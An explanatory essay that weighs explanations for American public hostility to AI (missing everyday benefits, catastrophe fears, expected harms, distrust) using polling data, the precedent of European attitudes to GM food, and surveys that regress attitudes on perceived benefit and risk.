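# Does public hostility to AI come from unclear everyday benefits or from fear of catastrophe?

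## What polls show about hostility to AI, and the explanations offered

Public hostility to artificial intelligence (AI) includes both negative judgements of the technology as a whole, which pollsters measure, and active opposition, such as campaigns to stop data centres. Both are common in the United States in 2026, although Americans have taken up AI quickly. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from a third in the summer of 2024. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*).

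People disagree about what causes the hostility. Some technology executives think AI does too little that ordinary people can see or use. Others blame warnings that AI could kill or overpower humanity, expected job losses and higher electricity bills, or a general distrust of the companies selling AI. A company that blames a lack of visible benefits will build consumer products and advertise them. If people are mostly worried about their jobs, the advertising may do little to reduce their hostility.

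Local opposition to data centres can also grow without people's views of AI getting worse. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey conducted in February and March and again in June and July, with mostly the same respondents. Between the two waves, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

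### What the polls ask

Pew's polls are the most useful series on overall judgement of AI. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9% (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

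Nearly all of that rise came in under eight months. Concern went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the start of August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and in the spring of 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Americans encountered the product, the first talk of what it might do to their work, and the warnings of disaster in the same period, so the timing fits almost any explanation. Although overall concern has been flat since 2023, McClain and Park show it rising from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and falling from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

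Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its 2021 question opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". With the new wording, the figure was 38% a year later, so the change probably had little effect. The June 2026 survey, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the rise from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 is too small to be evidence of a change in opinion.

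Being "more concerned than excited" about AI is also milder than being against it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll from March, interviewers asked about concern and excitement separately. Eighty per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both.

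To see how much the result depends on the question, Max Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research publication Our World in Data. He used the Pew, Annenberg and Quinnipiac surveys; one by Gallup and Bentley University, reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026); and one by the polling firm Ipsos, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

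| Survey | What respondents judged | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Effect on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
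| ABC News (Ipsos), October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | Not offered |

Roser's main finding is that negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row. The size of the gap varies, with Pew's respondents negative by more than five to one and Ipsos's by about four to three. Most of this difference comes from whether the survey offers a middle answer. When pollsters offer one, at least a third of people choose it and few give a positive answer. When they don't, the negative share is on average about 13 points higher and the positive share about 26 points higher. This comparison is rough because the surveys asked about different things, but it suggests that people in the middle lean towards AI by something like two to one when they have to choose. Quoting only the 9% therefore makes the public look more hostile than it is. Strong opinions are mostly negative, though, as 17% of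 Ipsos's respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Ipsos found an exception to this pattern when it asked whether AI is good or bad for the respondent personally, with 50% answering good and 49% bad. Similarly, in Pew's February survey, negative answers led by 24 points on society but by only 8 on the respondent's own life. Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life doesn't fit, since negative answers led 55% to 34%, and it is hard to say why.

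### Samples, trends and causes

Roser deliberately left out many polls and used five surveys, all with probability samples. This means the pollsters chose people at random from the population, either by dialling random telephone numbers or by recruiting a standing panel, mostly through letters to random addresses. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, often for small rewards. Some members answer without reading the questions, and people who sign up for surveys differ from people who don't in ways that weighting by age or education can't fully correct. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll where one in five adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew later put the same question to a random sample, and only 3% of that age group agreed.

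Polls outside his five sometimes disagree with them. In July 2026 the firm HarrisX found 56% of registered voters favourable to AI and 36% unfavourable, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) in the New York Post. Two months later, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported nearly the reverse, 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable, from a survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Both polls asked for a favourable or unfavourable view, so wording can hardly explain the gap. The HarrisX poll deserves less weight than the five random samples because it is a single poll with a result far from theirs.

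Polls give mixed evidence on whether hostility to AI is still growing. In Navigator's polling, opinion went from 49% favourable and 41% unfavourable in December 2025 to 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's rose from 31% to 39% in a year, but it had been 40% in 2023, so part of the recent rise is a return to an earlier level. Pew's results changed little.

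Even a poll with a perfect sample can't establish why people hold their opinions. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may make people like it more, but people who already dislike AI may also avoid it, and a third factor, such as the kind of job a person has, may affect both use and opinion. Between the survey's two waves, the share of non-users grew from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users who expected a negative effect rose from 46% to 54%, while the public as a whole did not become more negative. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if some of AI's critics had stopped using it, although the group is small (253 people in the summer) and the shift could be noise.

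Experiments avoid this problem by showing a message about AI to one randomly chosen group and comparing its answers with those of a group that didn't see it. Because chance alone decides who sees the message, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error must come from the message.

### Four explanations

The missing-benefits explanation is that people reject AI mainly because they see no clear benefit to themselves. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, gave its best-known statement in August 2026 on the Yahoo Finance podcast *Power Players*. ITPro's *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says companies need to start building useful AI* quotes him as saying, "Regular people in the United States do not like AI." He blamed both "a narrative issue", meaning that the industry talks about AI badly, and a shortage of products that regular people can use. He wanted people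 to be able to say they love AI because it gives them an on-demand doctor they could not otherwise afford.

As evidence, Chesky cited Y Combinator, the startup investor on whose board he sits, where 159 of the 175 companies in the latest batch sell to businesses. He said consumers have had little besides ChatGPT so far, and that they use it as an "interactive search product". He is right about how people use it. In Pew's February survey, 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose.

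The Next Web's *Airbnb's CEO says nobody builds AI for normal people* disputes Chesky's view that founders are "afraid" to build for consumers. It argues that startups with large computing bills sell to businesses because business customers pay, sign contracts for several years and put up with rough software, while consumers leave easily and expect the good version to be free. It also argues that licensing and liability hold back a doctor on demand more than the quality of the models does.

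Both objections concern why the products are missing. Chesky's argument is weaker at the next step, from missing products to public dislike. A count of startups measures what founders are building, not what the public resents. Consumer AI products also already exist, and 44% of adults use ChatGPT. The Ipsos results fit his argument poorly too. If people disliked AI because it did nothing for them, one would expect them to rate it worst for their own lives, but they split evenly on that question and rate it worse for society.

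*The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, an essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a different version of the argument. It says AI's technical achievements have not become "felt benefits" for most ordinary people because developers have concentrated on tools that help companies cut costs. A chatbot that replaces customer service staff benefits the employer but not the people who lost their jobs. Airbnb's AI, for example, now resolves 45% of customer inquiries and has cut support costs per booking by 16%. The essay's remedies include public rankings of which models have done the most good and public demonstrations that solve real problems. But it also blames layoffs, data centres and subsidies, so its broader complaint is that ordinary people bear the burdens of AI and get little in return. That is more plausible than Chesky's version, and a new app is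 less likely to solve the problem.

The catastrophe explanation is that people reject AI mainly because they fear it could kill or overpower humanity. Its most prominent advocates tend to think the fear is overblown. Windows Central reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said respected people with a "doomer narrative" had done "a lot of damage". His complaint is partly about investment, so he holds the explanation only loosely. In remarks carried by TechSpot, he worried that talk of the end of the world puts people off investing in AI that would be safer and more useful. Many people do report the fear when pollsters ask about it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but this does not show whether that concern is what makes people dislike AI.

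Critics of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly say that he stoked the backlash by warning of concentrated power and mass job losses, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). Those are mostly not warnings of extinction. Treating them as if they were makes the catastrophe explanation look stronger than it is, because a worker who turns against AI after hearing Amodei predict unemployment is afraid of losing income.

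The expected-harms explanation is that people reject AI mainly because they expect ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, higher bills or weaker human relationships. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman lists job fears, data centres and distrust of the technology companies among several causes that he calls "not mutually exclusive".

Amodei holds the distrust explanation, that people reject AI mainly because they distrust those who build and promote it. In August 2026 he called the public's view "fundamentally a crisis of trust", decades in the making, and denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause, as Fortune (2026) reported. He thought an advertising campaign would fail but "actually curing cancer" would work, and he conceded that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. So he accepts Chesky's complaint about products but rejects his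 complaint about the story, because people who distrust the industry will discount the story it tells. Both men have an interest in the explanations they favor. If Amodei is right, his own warnings escape most of the blame, and Chesky wants to turn Airbnb into a much bigger consumer service.

All four explanations can be true at once, of different people or of the same person. Someone who sees no use in AI has no benefit to weigh against a higher electricity bill. Someone who distrusts an AI company will not believe its promise of a cure, but may believe its warnings more readily, because a company has little obvious reason to criticize its own product. The dispute is only about how much each explanation contributes to the hostility.

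The missing-benefits explanation is the easiest of the four to test, because it commits its supporters to predictions that surveys and experiments can check. Some of these would hold under rival explanations too. People who gain from AI at work, for example, are often people whose jobs it does not threaten, so their goodwill could come from the gain or from the absence of fear. The five predictions are:

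- How useful people think AI is predicts their overall attitude better than how dangerous they think it is.
- People who gain from AI like it more than people who do not.
- Countries whose people expect to gain from AI are friendlier to it.
- Fear of catastrophe is weak, or people seldom volunteer it, or it has no relation to hostility.
- Showing people the benefits of AI changes their minds.

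## Genetically modified food and the idea that missing benefits cause rejection

The prediction that perceived usefulness matters more than perceived danger predates the argument about AI. Social scientists arrived at it around 2000 while trying to explain why Europeans had turned against genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from crops or animals whose DNA scientists have altered. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, sorted survey respondents by their pattern of answers. Among those with a clear pattern, the share who opposed GM food grew from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

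Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, suspected that many Europeans saw no benefit in GM food. Industry and regulators had concluded that the public was misjudging the risks and needed accurate information from experts it trusted. Risk assessments had found no danger peculiar to GM crops, and the advantages, such as higher yields and less pesticide, looked obvious to the people who had developed them. Gaskell and colleagues pointed out that this explanation assumes everyone agrees about the benefits.

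### What Europeans said

The suspicion that missing benefits cause rejection came from focus groups in ten European countries. Researchers held at least four discussions in each country, with five to eight people per group, and let them talk about biotechnology in their own words before introducing any terms. Participants spoke of dangers, but hardly anyone spoke of "risk" in the scientist's sense of a probability of harm. They also said the shops were already full of wholesome food and asked what GM food was for. Some questioned breeding pigs as organ donors when it might be easier to get more people to carry donor cards. Participants mostly approved of medical uses.

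Discussions like these show what opinions exist but not how common they are. To measure this, Gaskell and colleagues used the 1999 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, which reached about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Interviewers described seven applications of biotechnology, including GM food, GM medicines and genetic testing, and asked whether each was useful for society, risky for society and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged.

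The researchers then ran a regression to estimate how closely each judgement was related to support when the other judgements stayed the same. On a standardised scale, usefulness and moral acceptability had weights of 0.5 to 0.7, while risk typically had a weight between 0.2 and 0.35. Risk mattered, but much less than the industry's diagnosis implied.

The answers on medicine support the same conclusion. Among people with a clear pattern of answers, Gaskell found that 47% thought GM medicines risky but supported them anyway, and 13% opposed them. For GM food, 25% thought it risky but supported it, and 53% opposed it. The interviewers' examples may explain some of this gap, since they described GM medicine using insulin for diabetics, and GM food using more protein, a longer shelf life and a different taste. Europe had also just been through the "mad cow disease" crisis, which Gaskell thought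 had made people warier of anything they ate.

### One consideration that settles the matter

To look more closely at GM food, Gaskell and colleagues used two more concrete statements, that it "will bring benefits to many people" and that it "poses no risk to future generations". They sorted respondents into four groups by whether they agreed or disagreed with each statement.

| Group | Sees benefits | Sees risks | Share of sample | Share who would encourage GM food |
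|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

The 62% overstates how many people were sceptics. Interviewers asked only half of the respondents about GM food's dangers, and the researchers then dropped everyone who was neutral or didn't know. That left 4,524 people, or roughly half of those asked, so the sceptics were probably about a third of the public. They were still by far the largest group with an opinion.

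Gaskell and colleagues thought the sceptics might be judging GM food in a different way from everyone else. Someone who sees both benefits and risks has to weigh one against the other. A sceptic may instead use what decision theorists call a lexicographic heuristic, which means ranking the attributes by importance and ignoring the rest if the top one settles the question. If benefit ranks first and GM food offers none, the person has no reason to consider the risk. Reassurance about safety would then address something the sceptic had not considered.

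Across all four groups in the table, 33% of people would encourage GM food. If every sceptic came to see a benefit while still seeing a risk, and then behaved like the trade-off group, their support would rise from 17% to 52%, and overall support would rise by 22 points to 55%. If a safety campaign instead stopped every sceptic seeing a risk, but they still saw no benefit and behaved like the uninterested group, their support would rise only to 27%, and overall support would rise by 6 points to 39%.

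This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that sceptics who came to see a benefit would think like the people who already see one. Sceptics were also less optimistic about technology in general, knew less biology, were more often women and trusted government, industry and shops less. A sceptic who learned of a benefit would still be less trusting and less optimistic, and might well support GM food less than the 52% suggests. The calculation also assumes that all sceptics are persuaded at once, which no campaign achieves.

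Perceived risk also matters, mainly among people who see a benefit. Their support is 81% if they perceive no risk and 52% if they do, a difference of 29 points. Among people who see no benefit, the difference is 10 points. Gaskell and colleagues also found this pattern in a regression that controlled for trust, knowledge, gender, education and optimism about technology. The effect was small, however. Adding it to the model raised the share of variation in support that the model explained from 27.0% to 27.3%.

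A bigger problem for the lexicographic reading is that 17% of the sceptics and 27% of the uninterested would encourage GM food, although Gaskell and colleagues tentatively call perceived benefit a prerequisite of any support. By the table's figures, more than a third of all supporters of GM food denied that it would benefit many people, though some of them may have thought it useful in a narrower way. Gaskell and colleagues were cautious about their explanation because they had devised it after seeing the data and had not directly measured which attribute people ranked first. They conceded that a simpler account would also fit, in which everyone weighs benefit and risk but different groups weight them differently.

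### Dislike, morality and trust

A single survey also can't show which judgement came first. Gaskell's argument depends on people rejecting GM food because they see no benefit in it. But people who already dislike something tend to call it both useless and dangerous, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. Dislike alone would then produce a large group of "sceptics", and telling them about benefits might change little.

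Later marketing research gives some support to this reversed order. In a York University dissertation, Hingston (2018) found that shoppers accept GM products more readily, and have fewer moral objections to them, when the marketing suggests that the products are man-made. People seem to judge man-made things by what they do, but natural things partly by whether anyone has tampered with them. The American Marketing Association's *Why Consumers Don't See the Benefit of Genetically Modified Foods* (2018), which summarizes similar research, adds that people also saw more benefit in GM food when it was marketed this way. So at least some people who say that GM food has no benefits say so because they object to it.

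In Gaskell's first regression, moral acceptability weighed as much as usefulness, but the later analysis with the four groups left it out. This omission makes the missing-benefits explanation look stronger than the full set of answers warrants. Among opponents of GM food, 92% agreed that it is fundamentally unnatural even if it has benefits. But 57% of supporters agreed too, so many people hold this belief and support GM food anyway.

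In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans and found that 64% opposed genetic modification. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports higher shares in representative samples, with 81% of American opponents, 87% of German opponents and 93% of French opponents agreeing. If these opponents all mean it, no benefit will win them over, and the missing-benefits explanation is wrong about most of the opposition.

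Probably not everyone who says they oppose genetically modified (GM) food whatever its risks and benefits means it. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies of people who gave this absolutist answer and concludes that most either misunderstood the question or could not validly answer it. The question asks them to imagine GM food as safe and useful when they believe it is neither. Once the researchers clarified the question and screened out those who could not answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and beneficial, a majority were willing to welcome it there.

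A German survey gives another reason to doubt the literal reading. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) asked opponents whether they agreed with three absolutist statements. They asked supporters about mirror images of these, such as that GM crops should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. Opponents agreed with 2.3 of their three statements on average, and supporters with 1.4. Few people can want a technology that is all risk and no benefit, so some respondents must be using these statements to express how strongly they feel. The opponents' higher score suggests that they still have stronger moral convictions than supporters.

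Distrust is harder to separate from perceived benefits and risks. Gaskell and colleagues measured it by counting how many of three parties (government, industry and shops) a respondent thought were doing a bad job on biotechnology. People with more trust were more likely to see benefits and also more likely to see no risk. People who doubt a company's promises of safety may therefore also doubt its promises of benefits. But people can doubt a promised benefit for reasons other than distrust. According to Gaskell, many people in the West doubted that GM crops would feed poor countries because they saw shops full of food, often imported from those countries, and wondered why anyone needed GM food. In *A review of research on public attitudes to Genetically Modified foods*, written for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, Rowe and Watermeyer concluded that people rely on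 trust in place of knowledge when they know little about a subject. They also judged that perceived benefit would be critical to acceptance, more so than perceived risk.

### When GM food offered shoppers something

The early GM crops mostly helped farmers. Products that benefited shoppers are a better test of the theory, and Britain had one before the backlash. In February 1996 the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from GM tomatoes in prominently labelled cans. A can cost 29p, the same as ordinary purée, but held 170 grams instead of 142. Goddard (1998), in *A puree genius at his work*, reported sales of 1.6 million cans in about two and a half years, and in some shops the GM purée outsold the ordinary kind. The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes* reported that it had half the market in the two chains.

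*The GM success story that never was*, published by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, disputes what the purée's sales prove. It cites the researcher Peter Quaife, who argued that a sales promotion had passed for serious research into what consumers wanted. That is a fair objection to treating the purée as an experiment. Some shoppers still read the label and bought the can, although the low price may have attracted people who would otherwise have refused GM food.

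The GM tomato purée sold well, but Sainsbury's withdrew it after public concern about GM food grew early in 1999, according to a later editor's note in Chemistry World's *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves* (1996). The other chains also went "GM-free", at least in their own brands. Marks & Spencer told a parliamentary inquiry that its customers had demanded this. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?* reports that the number who had done so was rather small, and that even fewer customers wanted GM food. A modest saving on the purée had attracted buyers, but hardly any who would defend the technology. The withdrawals then seemed to confirm that something was wrong. One participant in Gaskell's British focus groups said, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

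Researchers from New Zealand later tested real purchases more carefully, at fruit stalls in six countries. They sold the same ordinary fruit under three labels, organic, low-residue and "100% spray-free, genetically modified", and varied the prices. They also gave other people a paper questionnaire offering the same choice. The Fish Site's *Consumers More Likely to Choose GM if Benefits Clear* reports that when organic fruit was priced 15% above the market price and GM fruit 15% below it, people in Sweden and New Zealand who filled in the questionnaire most often chose organic. Customers at the stalls there most often chose GM. Across the five European countries, GM fruit took between 15% and 43% of sales, depending on price. People may think more about doing the right thing when they answer a questionnaire than when they buy fruit.

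Evidence on health benefits comes mainly from questionnaires. NutraIngredients' *Functional and healthy GM foods have large market potential* (2015) reported research in which consumers were willing to pay 20% to 70% more for GM food with added vitamins or minerals. They accepted GM food that benefited only farmers if it was sold at a discount. This is what the missing-benefits explanation predicts, although respondents could say they would pay more without having to do so.

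Even so, many people refuse GM food after learning how it could benefit them personally. In *How to change consumer perception of crop biotechnology and GMO foods* (Zhang and Wilson, 2018), 35% to 50% of such people, depending on the product, would not buy it at any price. *Gene-Edited Meat* reports a 2022 survey about meat from animals whose DNA scientists have changed at chosen points. This survey is more informative because it also measured refusal without any stated benefit. In that case, 47% of respondents would always choose normal meat, whatever the discount. The figure fell to 40% when the edited meat promised better animal welfare, and to nearly 44% when it promised better human health. The benefits therefore reduced outright refusal by between 3 and 7 percentage points. They had more effect on the other respondents, since 41% of all respondents said they would pay an extra £1 a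 kilogram for better animal welfare.

Benefits do at least seem to work better than reassurance. Nguyen Pham and Naomi Mandel compared several kinds of pro-GM message, and the American Marketing Association's *Changing the Mind of an Anti-GM Consumer* summarises their findings. People with weak objections tended to go along with whatever message they saw. People with strong objections reacted as badly to a message that GM food was safe as to one that it was unsafe. Talking about benefits worked better with them, according to the association's *Against the Grain* (2019), which reports the same research. This is the best support for Gaskell's practical advice, though even the most effective message may not change most strong opponents' minds.

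People's attitudes to a genetically modified food depend on how it is made as well as what it offers. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 57% of people wanted to encourage transferring genes between apples, and 31% wanted to encourage transferring them into apples from other species, according to Atlas of Science's *Public attitudes to GM food*. Rowe and Watermeyer thought such differences were usually too small to have much effect on what people would pay, and that a product's purpose affects attitudes far more.

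### How far the comparison with AI goes

GM food and AI are most alike in who gained first. Early GM crops helped growers and seed companies while shoppers bore whatever risk there was, and critics of AI likewise complain that it mostly helps companies cut costs. People's tolerance of risky GM medicines also fits Dario Amodei's belief that curing cancer would do more for AI's reputation than an advertising campaign. If GM food is any guide, AI companies that respond to hostility only by saying their products are safe will persuade few of their firmest opponents.

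The biggest difference between AI and GM food is that people already use AI, usually by choice. Most Europeans in 1999 had no reason to seek out GM food, and when it reached them in unlabelled soya they had no easy way to refuse it. Gaskell and colleagues contrasted this with mobile phones, which spread quickly despite reports that they might damage the brain, because people found them useful and could choose whether to have one. Chatbots look much more like phones than GM food. On this reasoning, their spread should have softened opinion, but in Pew's surveys concern about AI has stayed level since August 2023 even as chatbot use has grown.

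People can choose not to open ChatGPT, but they can't easily avoid a nearby data centre, an employer's decision to automate or an automated customer service line. Unlabelled soya is a better comparison for these, and a useful chatbot may do little to make up for them.

Gaskell's questions were also about whether GM food was useful for society and would benefit many people, never whether it would benefit the respondent. The missing-benefits explanation of hostility to AI is about personal benefit. The two can differ, since Americans in the Ipsos survey rated AI better for themselves than for society. Someone who regularly uses AI and is glad to have it could still count as a sceptic on Gaskell's questions.

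## How people weigh AI's benefits against its risks

When Gaskell and colleagues compared judgements of biotechnology, usefulness counted for about twice as much as risk. If opinion about AI works the same way, how useful people think it is should predict their overall attitude better than how dangerous they think it is. Researchers usually test this with a simple equation:

value = a + b1 × perceived benefit + b2 × perceived risk

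"Value" is how good or bad a person thinks AI is overall. The weight b1 is how many points value rises when perceived benefit is one point higher and perceived risk stays the same. The weight b2 is the equivalent for risk, and it is normally negative because people like risky things less. The constant a is the value we expect from someone neutral about both. If all the ratings use the same scale, we can compare the sizes of b1 and b2 directly.

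As with the GM food survey, a large b1 doesn't show whether the perceived benefit or the overall opinion came first.

### Seventy-one statements about AI

The most detailed use of this equation for AI comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "supports me as a helper in my tasks" and "destroys humanity". Each of 1,100 adults rated a random 15 of these developments for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative they would find them. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. They also asked about harm to society, but dropped that question because the answers were so close to those on personal risk.

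Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the survey took place in early 2023. ChatGPT had come out only months before, so the ratings reflect early opinion.

In the equation for value, benefit had a weight of 0.710 and risk a weight of −0.504. Together they explained 96.4% of the variance in the value ratings. For example, participants rated the statement that AI "destroys many jobs" at −13.6 for benefit and 48.7 for risk. With the constant of 1.4, the equation predicts a value of 1.4 − 9.7 − 24.5, or −32.8, which is close to the actual average of −33.5.

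Each of the 71 data points in this regression is the average rating of one statement by roughly 230 people, and averaging cancels out most of the disagreement between them. The 96% therefore means that if we know how useful and how risky Germans on average found one possible development, we can predict very accurately how much they liked it compared with the others. This helps someone decide what to build, but it is little help in explaining why some people are hostile to AI and others aren't.

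That requires a regression in which each data point is a person. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) ran one on the same data and repeated both analyses with 119 academic AI experts.

| Regression | Weight of benefit | Weight of risk | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, over 1,100 people | 0.703 | −0.361 | 82% |
| Experts, over 119 people | 0.623 | −0.195 | 55% |
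| Public, over 71 statements | 0.710 | −0.504 | 96% |
| Experts, over 71 statements | 0.795 | −0.483 | 92% |

Benefit has the larger weight in every row, as the missing-benefits explanation predicts. Among the public, benefit ratings alone explain about 76% of the variance in value, risk ratings alone explain about 56%, and the two together explain 82%. Adding risk ratings to benefit ratings therefore explains only about 6 more percentage points of the variance, while adding benefit ratings to risk ratings explains about 26 more.

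Even the 82% is probably too high. Participants answered three similar questions about the same statement within seconds, and someone in a bad mood about AI would tend to answer all three negatively. The random selection of statements may also inflate the figure, because a person who happened to get 15 grim ones would rate them low on usefulness and value and high on risk, whatever they thought of AI in general.

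### Weights and levels

Benefit can have a larger weight than risk even if risk is the main reason the average opinion is negative. Across all 71 statements, Germans rated usefulness at −5.2, close to neutral, and risk at 34.7. In the statement regression, the lack of usefulness lowers the average value by 3.7 points and risk lowers it by 17.5. Adding the constant gives almost exactly the observed average of −19.7. On this arithmetic, the Germans were negative mainly because they saw a lot of risk.

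But this result depends heavily on the list. Several statements were negative by definition, such as AI being "misused by criminals", which had the lowest value (−66). With more everyday uses on the list, the average risk would have been lower. Participants gave a positive value to only 16 of the 71 statements. The highest were AI improving our health (24), keeping elderly people company in care (18) and helping with the respondent's own tasks (18).

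The medical statements bear on Brian Chesky's hope that an on-demand doctor would make people love AI. Participants rated AI that "carries out medical diagnoses" as the most useful development on the list and gave it a value of 16. They gave AI that "decides on medical treatments" a value of −15, rating it much less useful and more than twice as risky (46 against 21). The public seems to want AI diagnoses but to be wary of letting AI choose treatments, so a product that did both might get a mixed reception.

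The statement that AI "destroys humanity" had a value of −43. Eleven other statements scored lower, including AI supervising our private lives and AI deciding on hiring and firing. People also rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than all eleven except AI that leads to loneliness. They thought it unlikely within ten years, which may be why they did not find it more alarming.

### Experts and the public

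The public and the experts differ most clearly in how much weight they give to risk. In the regressions across people, risk has a weight of −0.361 for the public and −0.195 for the experts. This is about half the size of the weight on benefit for the public and a third for the experts. The expert figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but repeating the survey with similar experts would probably give a weight between about −0.09 and −0.30, which is still weaker than the public's.

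Brauner and colleagues suggest that risk matters less to experts because they are familiar with AI, or that the public has heard more negative stories. The survey tested neither explanation, so both are guesses. The regressions over statements show almost no difference between the two groups, with risk weights of −0.504 and −0.483. Experts and the public therefore give about the same weight to risk when they compare a riskier use of AI with a safer one. They differ in how closely a person's general sense of risk is related to their general opinion of AI.

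One possible reason is that the public's risk ratings partly reflect dislike of AI. Members of the public who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and this link was weaker among experts (−0.30). An expert who thinks AI is dangerous may still think it very useful, so their risk rating is a weaker sign of whether they like it.

The two groups' different weights matter less than their different perceptions of AI's usefulness and risk. The experts rated usefulness at 15.3 and risk at 19.3, while the public rated them at −5.2 and 34.7. If the public kept its own weights but saw AI's usefulness and risk as the experts do, the regression over people predicts that its average value would rise from −20 to about 0, slightly above the experts' −4. Seeing more benefit accounts for roughly 14 of those 20 points, and seeing less risk accounts for roughly 6. This supports the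 missing-benefits explanation more strongly than the overall average counts against it, because both groups rated statements from the same list.

The experts were not a random sample, though. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and published e-mail addresses, and most worked in Germany. People who think AI is useless are also unlikely to work in the field.

The gap is at least as wide in the United States. In a comparison that Pew published in 2025, 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public. The experts have good reason to expect this, since they earn their living from AI. They are also less worried about harm. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, said that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses. Because the experts expect both more gain and less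 harm, the comparison doesn't show which of the two makes them friendlier to AI.

Yam reported that a quarter of the public rated AI's benefits as high, and when Pew asked them why, 41% mentioned efficiency, such as freeing up time. Experts may overestimate how much of this benefit reaches other people. Nearly 80% of them thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of US adults said they did.

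### Newer surveys

A more recent American survey separates benefit from risk in a way that the German survey couldn't. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They asked separately how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, for the average American and for the respondent.

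| AI's effect on | Very or extremely risky | Very or extremely beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| The respondent | 24.1% | 25.3% |

About a quarter of respondents see large benefits in each row, but the share who see large risks is twice as high for society as for the respondent. If Americans judge AI more harshly for society than for themselves, as they did in the Ipsos poll, they seem to do so because they see more risk to society rather than less benefit.

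These answers also show that few people think AI has no benefits. About 32% expected little or no benefit for themselves, and 25% expected little or none for society. The largest group chose "somewhat beneficial" on both questions. Since most people see some benefit, the missing-benefits explanation can hold only if they find those benefits too small or too uncertain.

Eom and colleagues published percentages for each question and no regression, so their results don't show how much weight people give to benefits and risks. The results by age show that seeing large benefits and seeing large risks can go together. Adults aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to see large benefits for society (31%), and 53% of them also saw large risks. Among 18- to 25-year-olds, 57% saw large risks and only 24% saw large benefits, which fits the missing-benefits explanation better.

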